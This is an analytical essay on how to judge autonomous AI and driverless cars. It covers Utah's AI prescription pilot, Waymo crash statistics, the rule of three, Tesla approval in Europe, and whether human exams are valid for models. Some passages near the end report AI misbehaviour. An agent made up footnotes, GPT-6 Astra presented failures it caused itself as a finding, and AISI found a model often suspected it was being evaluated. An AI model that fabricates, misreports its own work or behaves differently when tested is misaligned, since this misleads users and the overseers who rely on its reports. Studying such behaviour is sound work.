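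The state's reply is reasonable for the first phase but doesn't settle what should happen later. The American College of Physicians argues that agreement between doctors and the software does not by itself show that the software can safely work alone. This seems right, because a high agreement rate is evidence that the software decides as a doctor would on the same information, but only indirect evidence that patients stay well.

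Bressman also criticises the pilot, although he supports licensing. He complains that companies are defining their own benchmarks, persuading regulators to accept them, and promising to study performance after deployment. He compares this with American medicine before the Flexner Report, when training had no agreed standard. In his view, Utah has given a machine the authority of a licence before deciding what a machine must demonstrate to get one.

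#### Where the pilot stands

About seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, and the state had begun an independent review. Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a check on 10% of cases, which would be much looser than the agreement's review of every renewal. The agreement's twelve-month term ended in October 2026 unless the state granted the one allowed extension of up to a year.

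By October the experiment had also grown. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots with four companies and reports that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) reports that Nolla Health, one of the newer participants, is moving into first prescriptions for acne. Within a year, Utah had gone from letting AI renew doctors' prescriptions to letting a company try out new ones. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, health law professor Michelle Mello considers most of the drugs on Doctronic's list low-risk, but warns that permission for one use of AI in healthcare soon leads to many others.

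### Licensing bills

Some politicians want to make such permissions permanent. ABC News reports that lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that writes model laws for states, has drafted a model licensing law called the *Clinical AI Services Act*, which was not yet the group's official policy. It would license the company that operates the system, and the licence would normally be provisional for at least two years. To get a full licence, the company would have to show that its system performed at least as well as a reasonably careful human clinician, and the system could do only the kinds of work for which the company had submitted evidence.

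The draft also contains a large loophole. If the regulator missed its deadline for a decision, usually 90 days, the company would automatically receive a provisional licence for up to 90 days once it had sworn that it met the minimum requirements. Such a licence could result from a staff shortage at the regulator, so it would be poor evidence that the product is safe.

The Healthy Technology Act, a bill in Congress, would let AI systems prescribe drugs if both the FDA and the state concerned had approved the systems. Bressman reported in April 2026 that the bill had not left committee. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah.

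### How close a licence comes to a safety case

The word "licence" suggests a broad permission, like a British driver's. The main proposals for machines are much narrower. Sivak and Schoettle's provisional licence keeps a car out of the snow, Bergman's rural model may not prescribe alone, and Doctronic's software may renew a statin but not start one. These limits on task and setting do the same work as an operating domain. Other terms of the Utah agreement also have close equivalents in a safety case:

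| In a safety case | In the Utah agreement |
|---|---|
| Operating domain | Renewals of listed drugs for Utah residents |
| Plan for leaving the domain | Referral to a doctor |
| Safety requirements | Checks on identity, dose, side effects, allergies and drug interactions |
| Evidence from tests | Doctors' review of renewals for the first 1,250 patients, then of a sample |
| Monitoring in service | Monthly reports to the state |

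The agreement contains no argument connecting these parts. A safety engineer would list the ways a renewal could hurt somebody, such as when a patient doesn't mention failing kidneys, and ask what would catch each one. She would also ask why 250 patients were enough for the first phase, rather than 2,500.

Supporters of licensing could answer that nobody writes such a list for a young doctor. Her training and exams give good reason to think that she will recognise dangers no examiner asked about, and a sufficiently capable model might earn the same presumption. That would be the real advantage of licensing over a safety case, since developers would not have to argue for each skill separately. But the proposals rely very little on this presumption, because they confine the model to one clinic and a few functions. Their supporters would have less reason to do this if they were confident that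 a model which passed its exams could handle any case that arose.

A regulator could ask for both a safety case and supervised phases. Utah could have required a safety case before the first patient used Doctronic's software. It would have set out the kidney problem and the size of each phase so that the medical board could challenge them. The supervised phases would then have tested the case's assumptions on real patients while a doctor could still stop a bad renewal.

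## The view that a measured safety record should decide

A third group would judge an autonomous system by its measured safety record, rather than by a safety case or licence, which are both used to predict how it will behave. They think that if the system harms fewer people than human workers do in the same conditions, that is enough to justify trusting it, however it works inside. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of American state highway safety offices, takes this view of driverless cars. In a statement reported by Smart Cities Dive, he said they "should be judged by consistent data collected over millions of miles", not by one viral video.

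Medicine offers a precedent for judging by results. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone could explain how it worked, because they could see that it was effective. Car insurers also base a teenager's premium on the claims of similar drivers, without asking how she decides when to brake.

A measured safety record would also avoid the semantic gap. Engineers can't list everything a good driver knows, but a car that lacks some important piece of common sense should eventually crash because of it, and the record will include that crash. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, similarly argues that its cars could not crash so much less than people do if they were unable to handle the difficult situations people face. The rarer the harm caused by a missing piece of common sense, the longer it takes to show up in the record.

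### How many miles are enough

Suppose that a car has the same small chance, r, of killing someone in every mile it drives. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn). To have 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, the tester needs enough miles that a car with rate r would get through them without a death only 5% of the time:

- e^(−rn) = 0.05
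- rn = ln 20 ≈ 3
- n ≈ 3 ÷ r

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 6,000 test approaches for the hospital shuttle's cameras also came from this rule, since 3 ÷ (1/2,000) = 6,000.

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to American roads in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. With their figures for human drivers in 2013, the rule gives:

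| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, but only about two months to reach the injury figure. The American death rate has since been somewhat higher, at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), which would lower the 275 million miles to between 214 and 273 million.

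These are minimum distances, because they assume that no one dies during the test. If one person died, the car would need to drive 435 million miles to support the same claim, and after two deaths it would need 578 million. Even a car with a fifth of the death rate of human drivers would have a 45% chance of killing at least one person in 275 million miles.

It is much harder to show that a car is safer than human drivers when it is only slightly safer. By Kalra and Paddock's method, it would take about 5 billion miles to show that a car with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers was any safer. Measuring a death rate similar to the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

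### What the robotaxi records show

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. American companies must report crashes involving driverless cars to the federal road safety regulator. Waymo compares its reports with police records of human crashes in the same counties, and publishes its mileage and crash data for anyone to download. Its published reductions imply these counts:

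| Outcome | Crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals here allow for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for mistakes in the human benchmark. Crashes are included regardless of who was at fault.

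Waymo did this analysis itself, using methods its researchers had published in a peer-reviewed journal. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts that their earlier papers found a similar pattern. Over the first 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmark. A second paper, covering 56.7 million miles, found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at junctions. In the latest data, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes of this type, where human drivers would have had 404.

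The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' driverless and test cars. For each crash, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a well-known company's name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for about a fifth of the crashes, and counted every "maybe" as a "yes", the less favorable choice for the cars.

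That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Its injury crash rate was 81% lower (68% to 89%). Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers.

The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 3% higher. The Austin figure is based on two crashes. Waymo's more recent data, from 21 million miles in Austin, show 84% fewer injury crashes.

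Insurance claims support the same conclusion. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than with human-driven cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were still 86% and 90% when the researchers compared Waymo's cars only with recent human-driven models, to account for Waymo's cars being newer than most.

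#### Deaths

There is much less evidence on deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes among Waymo's cars. Over the same years, human drivers in those cities were in fatal crashes 4,895 times in about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, an average human driver would have been in about one fatal crash over Waymo's 50 million miles, with a one-in-three chance of being in none. By the rule of three, Waymo's cars would have to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that their rate was lower than that of human drivers.

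Waymo has driven twice that distance, but it doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage still too small for a meaningful test. Its three crashes in the most serious category could include deaths. Human drivers would be expected to have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles, so a useful comparison may soon be possible. For now, the data strongly suggest that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer crashes that kill or badly injure people than human drivers are, but they don't show how much of that reduction is in deaths.

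### Matching the human benchmark

A comparison like this can undercount human crashes. According to federal estimates that Waymo cites, people don't report about 32% of injury crashes and 60% of property-damage-only crashes to the police. Robotaxi companies have to report far more of theirs. Waymo therefore raises the human injury crash rate to account for unreported crashes. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%.

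Another mistake is to compare a rate of crashes with a rate of crashed vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Comparing it with 1.9 would make its cars look nearly twice as dangerous as they are.

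Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS put the human rate at 1.27. Location is the main reason for this gap, and the correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of it. Teoh and colleagues used an average for the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and dense districts have more crashes. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, but the result depends heavily on the weighting. Even so, Waymo's own rate in San Francisco, 0.67, is only about half of the lower benchmark, so the choice of benchmark greatly changes the size of Waymo's advantage but does not remove it.

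Neither analysis adjusts for time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual totals. This may well bias the comparison against the robotaxis, since driving late at night is riskier and 41% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. But about half of the Waymo cars in those crashes had nobody inside to be hurt. That can't explain the whole reduction in injuries, because airbag deployments fell by about as much, and Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard.

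Both analyses also leave out motorways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, so its record gives no direct evidence about motorway safety. Both compare the cars with an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers. Whether the law should require the cars to be safer than that average is a separate question.

### When the software changes

The rule of three assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes over the miles counted. Lorenzo Strigini, who studies the reliability of computer systems at City St George's, University of London, makes this point about Kalra and Paddock's calculation in an email quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. A robotaxi company breaks this assumption by updating its software and moving into new districts.

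Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions, and argues that separating them would leave too few miles for each version. Safety researchers often do the same with older technology, for instance when they study automatic braking across several manufacturers. Pooling could still hide a bad update, because the record would also include years of good driving.

A rough comparison of two editions of Waymo's data shows no sign that the updates have made the cars worse. Up to December 2025, Waymo had counted 122 injury crashes in 170.7 million miles, or 0.71 per million. The June 2026 edition adds about 100 million miles and 61 injury crashes, or 0.61 per million. The rate of crashes with an airbag deployment rose slightly, from 0.28 to 0.32 per million. Both changes are small enough to be chance. The number of crashes with serious injuries or deaths stayed at three, though Waymo may still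 be waiting for some recent police reports.

A large fleet can also test a new version quickly, at least for common kinds of harm. Waymo's cars now drive roughly 17 million miles a month. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 63 injury crashes and Waymo's cars have about 11, so an update that lost most of this advantage would be noticeable within weeks. A month is far too short to compare deaths, because even human drivers would average fewer than one fatal crash.

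Waymo, which has the strongest safety record in the industry, decides whether each software release is ready before deploying it, using a safety case and a set of tests. It doesn't base that decision on its crash record, which it uses later to check whether the process works.

### The people exposed first

A safety record exists only after a system has operated where it could hurt people. Supporters of this approach can reply that the first users of any new technology take a risk, and that a company can limit the risk by starting with a small deployment. In 2020, Waymo's cars drove 74,000 miles in Phoenix without a human driver. On Waymo's benchmark for the city, human drivers would have had about 0.14 injury crashes over that distance. If the cars had been ten times as dangerous as human drivers, they would have had one or two injury crashes, and Waymo could have stopped there. By 2024 they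 were driving 20.9 million miles a year in Phoenix, and cars that dangerous would have had about 400 injury crashes over that distance.

This is a good reason to let a fleet grow only as fast as its record justifies. It doesn't help with the first 74,000 miles, when there was almost no driverless record. Companies can put a safety driver in the car, but that doesn't always protect the public. An Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Somebody has to judge from other evidence whether the machine is fit to begin, and waiting too long does harm if the machine would have prevented crashes.

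### Combining engineering evidence with miles

Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes no knowledge of the car before it is driven. Strigini agrees with their conclusion only where a clean driving record is the sole evidence of safety. With Bayesian statistics, an assessor can also use other evidence, starting with a probability based on the engineering evidence and revising it as the miles accumulate.

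Suppose that an assessor has studied a car's safety case and watched its tests. She thinks it 90% likely that the car works as intended and will be in 0.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. She leaves a 10% chance that the engineers missed something serious and the true rate is 10. The car then drives 50 million miles without a fatal crash:

- chance of this record if the car works as intended: e^(−0.25) ≈ 0.78
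- chance of this record if it is seriously flawed: e^(−5) ≈ 0.007
- chance that it is seriously flawed, given the record: (0.1 × 0.007) ÷ (0.1 × 0.007 + 0.9 × 0.78) ≈ 0.001

Fifty million miles would have been far too few by themselves, but combined with the engineering evidence, they lowered the estimated chance of a serious flaw from one in ten to about one in a thousand.

Road miles are much weaker evidence against a moderate flaw. If the flawed car's rate were 3 per 100 million miles, a little worse than the human rate of 2.2, the same clean record would leave a 3% chance that the car had the flaw. An assessor who distrusted the company's engineers and started with a 50% chance of the moderate flaw would still put it at 22% after seeing that record. People who disagree about the engineering will therefore keep disagreeing about the death rate until the fleet has driven a very long way.

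Insurers use a related method called credibility weighting. They combine a customer's own claims with a broader estimate, and rely more on the claims as they accumulate. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* applies this method to driverless cars that move into new conditions, where an old record may be a poorer guide.

A safety case can thus make a short record more informative, and the record can reveal flaws in the safety case. Both depend on evidence that someone other than the developer can examine. Teoh and colleagues could compare only Waymo's cars with human drivers, because other companies publish little or nothing about how far their driverless cars travel.

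### Tesla's system in Europe

The European Union dispute over Tesla's driving software shows what happens without such evidence. The software, formerly called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), can steer, brake and accelerate in cities and on country roads. It is partly autonomous, so a driver must supervise it throughout.

Tesla's crash record reflects both the software and the driver. Suppose that the software would cause a crash every 50,000 miles on its own, and that drivers step in to prevent 99 out of 100 of those crashes. The cars would then crash only once in 5 million miles, but that rate would be a poor measure of the software's safety. The rate would also get worse if drivers came to trust the system and watched less closely. To judge the software, outsiders would need to know how often drivers took over, what would have happened if they hadn't, and how many miles the cars drove on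 each type of road. They cannot check Tesla's data the way the IIHS checked Waymo's.

The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, gave Tesla's assisted-driving system preliminary approval in April 2026, and nearly a dozen countries have since followed, according to Faisal (2026) in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*. EU-wide approval requires a vote by the member states. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, objected early on, complaining in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that a committee meeting behind closed doors could allow hands-off driving across Europe based on a single national approval. Germany's transport minister, by contrast, wants the EU to approve the system quickly, as Stan (2026) reports in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*.

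Without a shared crash record, officials have concentrated on what they can observe directly. Regulators worried that the old name would mislead drivers, so Tesla now sells the system in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving. The software could also exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, or 75 km/h on a 50 km/h street. In November the RDW approved Tesla's request to cut this margin to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Both changes can be justified without crash statistics, but they don't show whether drivers who use the system crash less than those who don't.

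The committee has discussed the system at two meetings without voting, and may vote on 15 December. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the European Commission has said Tesla must make further safety changes before it can receive EU-wide approval. Countries that have not done their own tests must largely decide whether to trust the RDW's judgement.

Teoh and colleagues suggest that the United States require companies to report their mileage in a standard form, by month and place, and to separate driverless from supervised driving. Europe could adapt this remedy. For a system like Tesla's, regulators would also need a record of every time the driver had to step in.

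## Whether a test of human competence shows the same thing about a machine

When outsiders have no usable safety record, as with Tesla's software in Europe, they have to rely more on tests. Supporters of licensing would often use tests designed for people, such as the US medical licensing exam. Bergman and his co-authors would require a model to match the median human candidate on that exam. Engineers who prefer safety cases doubt that a machine's score means the same as a person's, and this is the main disagreement between the two camps.

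### What a score measures

A test is *valid* for a purpose if its scores support the conclusions people draw from them. Few tests directly measure what matters. A medical examiner can't see clinical judgement, so she infers it from written answers. This works only if candidates with better judgement tend to give better answers.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) describe in *Position* how psychologists check that a test works in this way. They choose a trait to measure and write questions that should reflect it. Then they try the questions on a sample of the people the test is for and see whether the answers vary together as expected. They usually revise the questions and repeat the trial several times. The resulting test is only for that population. For example, the SAT, which American universities use in admissions, is suitable for older teenagers but not for small children.

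In the simplest statistical model, a score depends on the trait like this:

score = baseline + loading × trait + noise

A test has *measurement invariance* across two groups if candidates with the same level of the trait it measures have the same distribution of scores in both groups. If the groups differ in their baseline or their loading (how strongly the trait affects the score), equal scores no longer mean equal levels of the trait.

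Suppose that an exam has 100 marks and that clinical judgement could also be put on a scale from 0 to 100. Ignoring noise, the imaginary figures might be:

- medical students: score = 20 + 0.8 × judgement
- a model trained on thousands of past papers: score = 75 + 0.1 × judgement

A student who scores 80 has a judgement of 75, but a model with the same score has a judgement of 50. The model would score 75 even with no judgement. If chance could move its score by five marks either way, a score of 80 would be consistent with any level of judgement from 0 to 100.

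### The argument against human tests

Sühr and colleagues think that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests specifically for AI. They compare the current practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

One example shows how easily a machine can get a human-looking score. Personality questionnaires often include pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and the scorer reverses the answers to one of each pair. If a model answers 4 out of 5 to everything, the scorer turns half of the 4s into 2s, and the average is 3. In one sample of people, the average scores on five personality traits lay between 2.89 and 3.66, so a model that only repeated a number would seem to have an ordinary human personality.

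Sühr and colleagues warn of "false certification" by professional exams, in which a good mark leads people to trust a system with work it can't do. They mention three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had made up. This is weak evidence that exam results mislead anyone, since the lawyers may never have seen the system's marks. But it is a good example of a failing that bar examiners have little reason to test for, because human candidates seldom invent a precedent without knowing it.

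The argument is most convincing against claims that a model has intelligence or a personality in the human sense. A regulator doesn't need to settle whether it does. If models with higher exam marks reliably harmed fewer patients, the exam would be useful even if nobody could say what it measured.

Sühr and colleagues accept that *benchmarks*, the standard sets of questions developers use to compare models, are good for ranking them. When researchers rebuild a benchmark with new examples, the models often come out in the same order, though their scores can change a lot. But Sühr and colleagues add that the order is stable only among models trained on the same data. A higher score therefore gives a regulator some reason to believe that one version of a model is better than another, but matching the median doctor's score gives much less reason to believe that a model is as good as a doctor.

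### Competence in an unfamiliar form

People can also make the opposite mistake and deny that a machine is competent because it doesn't work as a person would. A British driving examiner marks a learner down for not checking her mirrors. A driverless car with cameras and laser scanners facing in every direction doesn't need mirrors, so an examiner who strictly followed the human marking sheet would fail it for lacking a habit that people need because they can't see in every direction at once.

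Biologists face this problem when they compare species. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) point out in *Just aware enough* that crows are highly social while octopuses and their relatives mostly live alone, so the two need different information and succeed in different ways. A test built around social interaction would probably underrate the octopus. They recommend judging artificial systems the same way, by what each needs to register and act on in its own surroundings, and they want the evaluation to predict how well each system will do its tasks. The York engineers ask for something similar, although Meertens and colleagues are writing about awareness, not safety.

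Judgements about what a machine can't do may also become outdated quickly. In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) argued that current models could repeat insights people had written down but could not solve a problem that needed a new insight. Five months later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

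Another of Roitblat's arguments, that a correct answer doesn't reveal the method behind it, has lasted better. Suppose someone removes two opposite corners from a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. A computer could try every arrangement and report that they can't. Someone else might notice that each domino covers one black square and one white one, and that the missing corners were the same colour. Both answers are right, but only the second method would immediately settle the question for a larger board. An examiner who sees only the answers can't tell which candidate could solve the larger board this way.

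### Right answers from the wrong rule

Psychologists distinguish *performance*, what someone does on a test, from *competence*, the underlying ability the test is meant to reveal. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tried to measure the two separately. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about 16 simple ideas such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

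The researchers tested three models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They presented each puzzle both as a picture and as text, with a number for each colour. Each model had to produce the finished grid and state its rule in words. Members of the team judged whether the rule was the intended one, a different one that happened to fit the examples, or wrong. The researchers had similar data from people, who had worked from pictures.

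In one puzzle, the solver had to pick out the colour in the middle of a row, with each colour represented by an arbitrary number. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appeared least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This gave the right answer, but the same rule could have failed if the colours had been numbered differently.

With a moderate amount of computation and access to programming tools, the models did as follows:

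| Model | Correct grids, from text | Share of these with an unintended or wrong rule | Correct grids, from pictures | Intended rule stated, from pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People produced the correct grid 73% of the time, and about 7% of their correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. On the text puzzles, o3 gave correct answers slightly more often than people did, but it relied on unintended or wrong rules nearly four times as often.

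The results from pictures show the opposite error. All three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid, partly because they got the grid's size wrong. Someone who saw only Gemini's 5.8% accuracy on the grids would have badly underrated its ability to infer the rules. This distinction matters to an engineer, who might fix poor vision with a better camera or image software but would need a different remedy for a bad rule. For a passenger, a car that had the right rule but misread the road would be no safer than one that had the wrong rule.

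The gap between models and people is uncertain. Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers, because these were missing or unclear. If all of those rules had been unintended or wrong, the human figure would have been about 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true figure could well be above 7%. The people also never saw the number codes that misled some of the models.

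A model's stated rule is also not always the one it used. The rules matched the models' grids in over 90% of the cases the team checked, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that the models used them. When the researchers ran 48 puzzles three times, each model's rules fell into the same category on all three runs only a little over half the time. The study therefore describes general tendencies of three models that their developers have since replaced, rather than a fixed way that AI solves puzzles.

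An unintended rule can still be safe. A car might detect every cyclist by a feature that no person would notice. But an examiner who can't tell which rule a machine follows has less reason to expect it to keep succeeding when its surroundings change.

### Guessing the rest from a few answers

Every short exam depends on someone's judgement about what a few answers reveal about a person's other abilities. A teacher who sees a pupil solve a quadratic equation can safely assume that the pupil can also add. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people make similar assumptions about AI.

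For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan collected about 19,000 human judgements across 79 kinds of task. Participants saw whether a respondent had answered one question correctly, then judged how likely the same respondent was to answer another correctly. Their judgements were consistent enough for software to predict. The researchers then worked out which questions people would give to each model. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on those questions, because the larger model's correct answers made people confident about other questions that it went on to get wrong.

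In *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024), Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphael Raux tested people's expectations of an AI using standardised maths questions. Participants expected the AI to do worse on questions that people find harder. If it failed an easy one, they took this as strong evidence that it would fail harder ones too. But a question's difficulty for people was not correlated with whether the AI answered it correctly.

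Both studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may fail more predictably. But Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) suggests that the problem had not gone away by February. A researcher at Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, asked an AI agent to copy a finished article from one website to another. The agent copied the main text but made up the footnotes. Few employers would think to test whether someone who can analyse economic data can also copy a footnote.

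Examiners can test a young doctor on a few diseases because her training covered the others. This is one of the main reasons for trusting a short exam, and it is weaker for a model. Without a similar reason to expect that a model with some abilities also has the others, examiners would have to test many more abilities, including some that seem too easy to be worth testing.

### Scores compared with the work itself

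Benchmark designers usually need questions that a computer can mark, so they tend to choose tidy tasks with clear answers, unlike much paid work. To see how much this difference matters, Epoch AI took tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing charts and planning research, and graded models against the standard it expects of employees.

Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in October 2026. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leaders, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. That was still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set up an experiment on other models and allowed them so little computation that 22% of the runs produced no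 answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

A month later, Epoch published results for newer versions in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were nearly tied at the top of Epoch's index, which combines results from many benchmarks, but on Epoch's own work GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. An employer choosing between them by index score would have had no reason to expect so large a difference.

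This may be partly because any single index hides differences between skills. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives an example from the previous versions. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on software engineering alone, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167.

Epoch's comparison covers only a few tasks at one organisation, so a different employer might have found a smaller gap or one in the opposite direction. In October, the two models that did best on the work were also among the highest scorers on the index. Benchmark scores therefore seem to be a reasonable way to choose which models to try, but a poor way to decide which of them is ready to do a particular job alone.

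The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects, including architecture, video and data analysis, and human judges compare the results with a paid professional's work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent's work was at least as good as the professional's in 2.5% of projects when the index began, and Claude Fable 5 later raised this to 15.8%. Checks against real work therefore also go out of date quickly, and anyone relying on them has to repeat them for each new model.

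### Systems that recognise a test

A machine's behaviour, like a person's, can depend on whether someone is testing it. A learner may drive carefully for 40 minutes because an examiner is sitting beside her, and then speed home. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the conditions of an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. American regulators found that on the road some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a general-purpose model may detect signs of a test without anyone programming it to do so.

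Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines such models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) includes tests of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This makes good behaviour in those tests weaker evidence of how the model would behave in ordinary use, though the figure doesn't show that the model was sure it was being tested or that it behaved better as a result.

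Learner drivers always know when they are being tested. States can still license them, partly because crash statistics show how new drivers behave without an examiner present, but a new model has no such statistics.

Unlike driving examiners, testers can copy a real request, with all its untidy details, and give it to the model many times, or review a random sample of its ordinary work afterwards. If a pharmacy's software made far more mistakes on real prescriptions than on the test set, doctors who checked a sample of both could see the difference. Such checks are harder for rare emergencies, which testers usually have to stage.

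### What would restore the analogy with people

A large enough study could show whether an exam mark means the same for a model as for a doctor. Researchers might give the same exam to several dozen models from different developers and a group of newly qualified doctors. Each model and doctor would then handle a thousand similar cases under supervision, without being told which ones would be scored. Senior doctors would count the harmful mistakes without knowing who or what had made them.

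The analogy would hold if a model and a doctor with the same exam mark made harmful mistakes about as often and of about the same severity. Researchers would also have to check that a model that handled difficult cases well was reliable on simple ones. Finally, the result would have to hold for models released after the study, because their developers might have trained them on the exam. An examiner could then infer about as much from a model's mark as from a doctor's, which would give licensing by examination a much stronger basis.

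Until there is evidence that a machine's exam marks predict how well it works, a good mark is a reason to let it begin supervised work but not to let it work alone. Utah could start collecting some of this evidence now by giving the Doctronic and Legion systems the same exam and comparing their marks with the mistakes doctors find in the systems' prescription renewals.

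## Whether evidence holds when the task or the surroundings change

An examiner learns more from supervised work than from a written exam, but supervised work is still evidence about the place where it was done. Utah's doctors can find out how well Doctronic's software renews prescriptions for Utah residents. Before another state relied on their findings, someone would have to show that its patients and pharmacy records resemble Utah's in every respect that affects how well the software works.

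People usually make a similar assumption about one another without stating it. A woman who passed her driving test in Leeds may hire a car in Calais, although no examiner has watched her drive on the right. But she knows she is in France and can slow down if a roundabout confuses her. Other people can also guess what she will find hard, because ice, darkness and unfamiliar signs are hard for them too.

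A machine may keep operating as before when its surroundings change, and it may be affected by changes that people would overlook. Moving a camera from a car's roof to its bumper might make little difference to a person viewing the images but greatly affect a model trained on rooftop images. In each of the three cases below, someone's assumption about the operating domain turned out to be false. The Uber and Epic cases are over, but regulators are still investigating the school bus case.

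### Uber's test car, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a point with no crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

Uber had limited its tests in the area to roads it had mapped in detail, speeds up to 45 mph, and weather without heavy rain or snow, but it allowed driving at night. The road where Herzberg died was mapped, dry, and lit by street lights. The car was within every limit Uber had set, but none of those limits concerned how people cross roads.

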